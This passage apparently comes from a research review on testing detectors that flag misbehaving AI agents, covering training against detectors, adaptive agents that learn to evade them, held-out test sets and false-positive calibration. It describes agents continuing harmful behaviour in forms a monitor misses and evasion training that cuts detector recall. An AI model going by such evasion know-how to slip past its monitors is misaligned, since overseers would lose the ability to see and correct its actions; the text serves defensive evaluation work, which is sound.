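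In the third situation, developers penalize a model during training for behavior that a detector flags. Training then favors any behavior that avoids the penalty. The model may stop misbehaving, or it may continue in a form that the detector misses, which can happen without any intention to deceive. Alarms fall in both cases. To tell them apart, developers need evidence that wasn't used in training, such as results from a separate detector or a human review of a random sample of unflagged runs.

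Related evidence comes from *Co-Evolving Behavioral Agents and Detectors for Adaptive Information Operations* (2026), which tests detectors of accounts that take part in online influence campaigns. BERT, a language model used as a detector, had an F1 of 0.88 on familiar campaigns, 0.52 on a campaign by an unfamiliar actor, and 0.41 and 0.26 against two kinds of adapted software agent. Two detectors that looked beyond individual accounts still scored 0.70 and 0.79 on the unfamiliar actor, which gives some support to the idea that coordinated behavior is harder to disguise than individual posts.

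The study also trained new agents to evade each detector while the detector stayed fixed. By the end of training, the most robust detector missed 18% to 23% of cases. The agents imitated social media accounts and didn't have to complete a technical task, so these figures don't transfer to tool-using agents. They do show that this kind of training can make a detector much less effective without making it useless.

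### A fair test

Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven evaluations of trajectory detectors, and only Dang's included an attacker who adapted to the detector. A fair test would include such an attacker and meet three other conditions.

A detector should be tested on incidents that its developers did not use to build it. *StepShield* (2026) does this with 108 runs by misbehaving agents, generated from incident templates kept out of development, and 108 matching clean runs. Without such separation, a detector may only need to recognize familiar text. In AgentDojo, Abbasi and colleagues found five fixed strings that identified hijacked runs with an AUROC of 0.998, so a high score there doesn't show that a detector can handle new wording. Varying wording, tools, order and idle steps separately would also show which changes the representation is robust to.

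Testers should leave all runs from at least one framework out of training and report how many of its tools also appear in the training data. In Abbasi and colleagues' experiment with hidden tool names, the network that read tool sequences ranked attacks best when every name was visible, but simpler detectors did better when about half of the calls used unknown tools. If a detector fails on the excluded framework, training a second version on runs from that framework would show whether the representation is at fault or only the training data.

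Testers should use an informed adversary and state what it knows, how many attempts it gets and whether it sees the detector's decisions. The adversary should adapt to the detector under test instead of reusing attacks on older ones. An evasion should count only if the harm still occurs, since a run that avoids detection by abandoning the harm is a success for the defender. If developers intend to use the detector in training, testers should also train a model against it.

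The testers should choose a false-positive rate in advance, set the threshold on separate innocent runs, and then compare recall across all conditions. Otherwise a detector can appear robust simply by flagging more of everything. *Reassembling Distributed Risk* (2026), which studies harm spread over several turns of one run, shows why the innocent runs must be varied. A defense called MAGE refused no legitimate steps in 20 file-handling tasks but interfered with three of ten database tasks and two of ten terminal tasks. The paper's own defense interfered with none of the 50 tasks. Most domains had only ten tasks, though, so finding no interference in one of those domains is compatible with a true rate of up to 31%.

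A detector would have to process about 3,000 clean runs without a false alarm to show with 95% confidence that its false-positive rate is below 0.1%. *StepShield*'s 108 clean runs could at best show that the rate is below about 3%. *StepShield* also bases its precision estimate on the share of runs in its own collection that involve misbehavior, 8.1%, which may be far higher than in everyday use.

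Testers could also remove events from the logs and check which matches remain. This would measure how much a detector depends on complete logging, and it requires no adversary. Heinzl and Nissl found no robustness test of this kind among the host detectors they reviewed.
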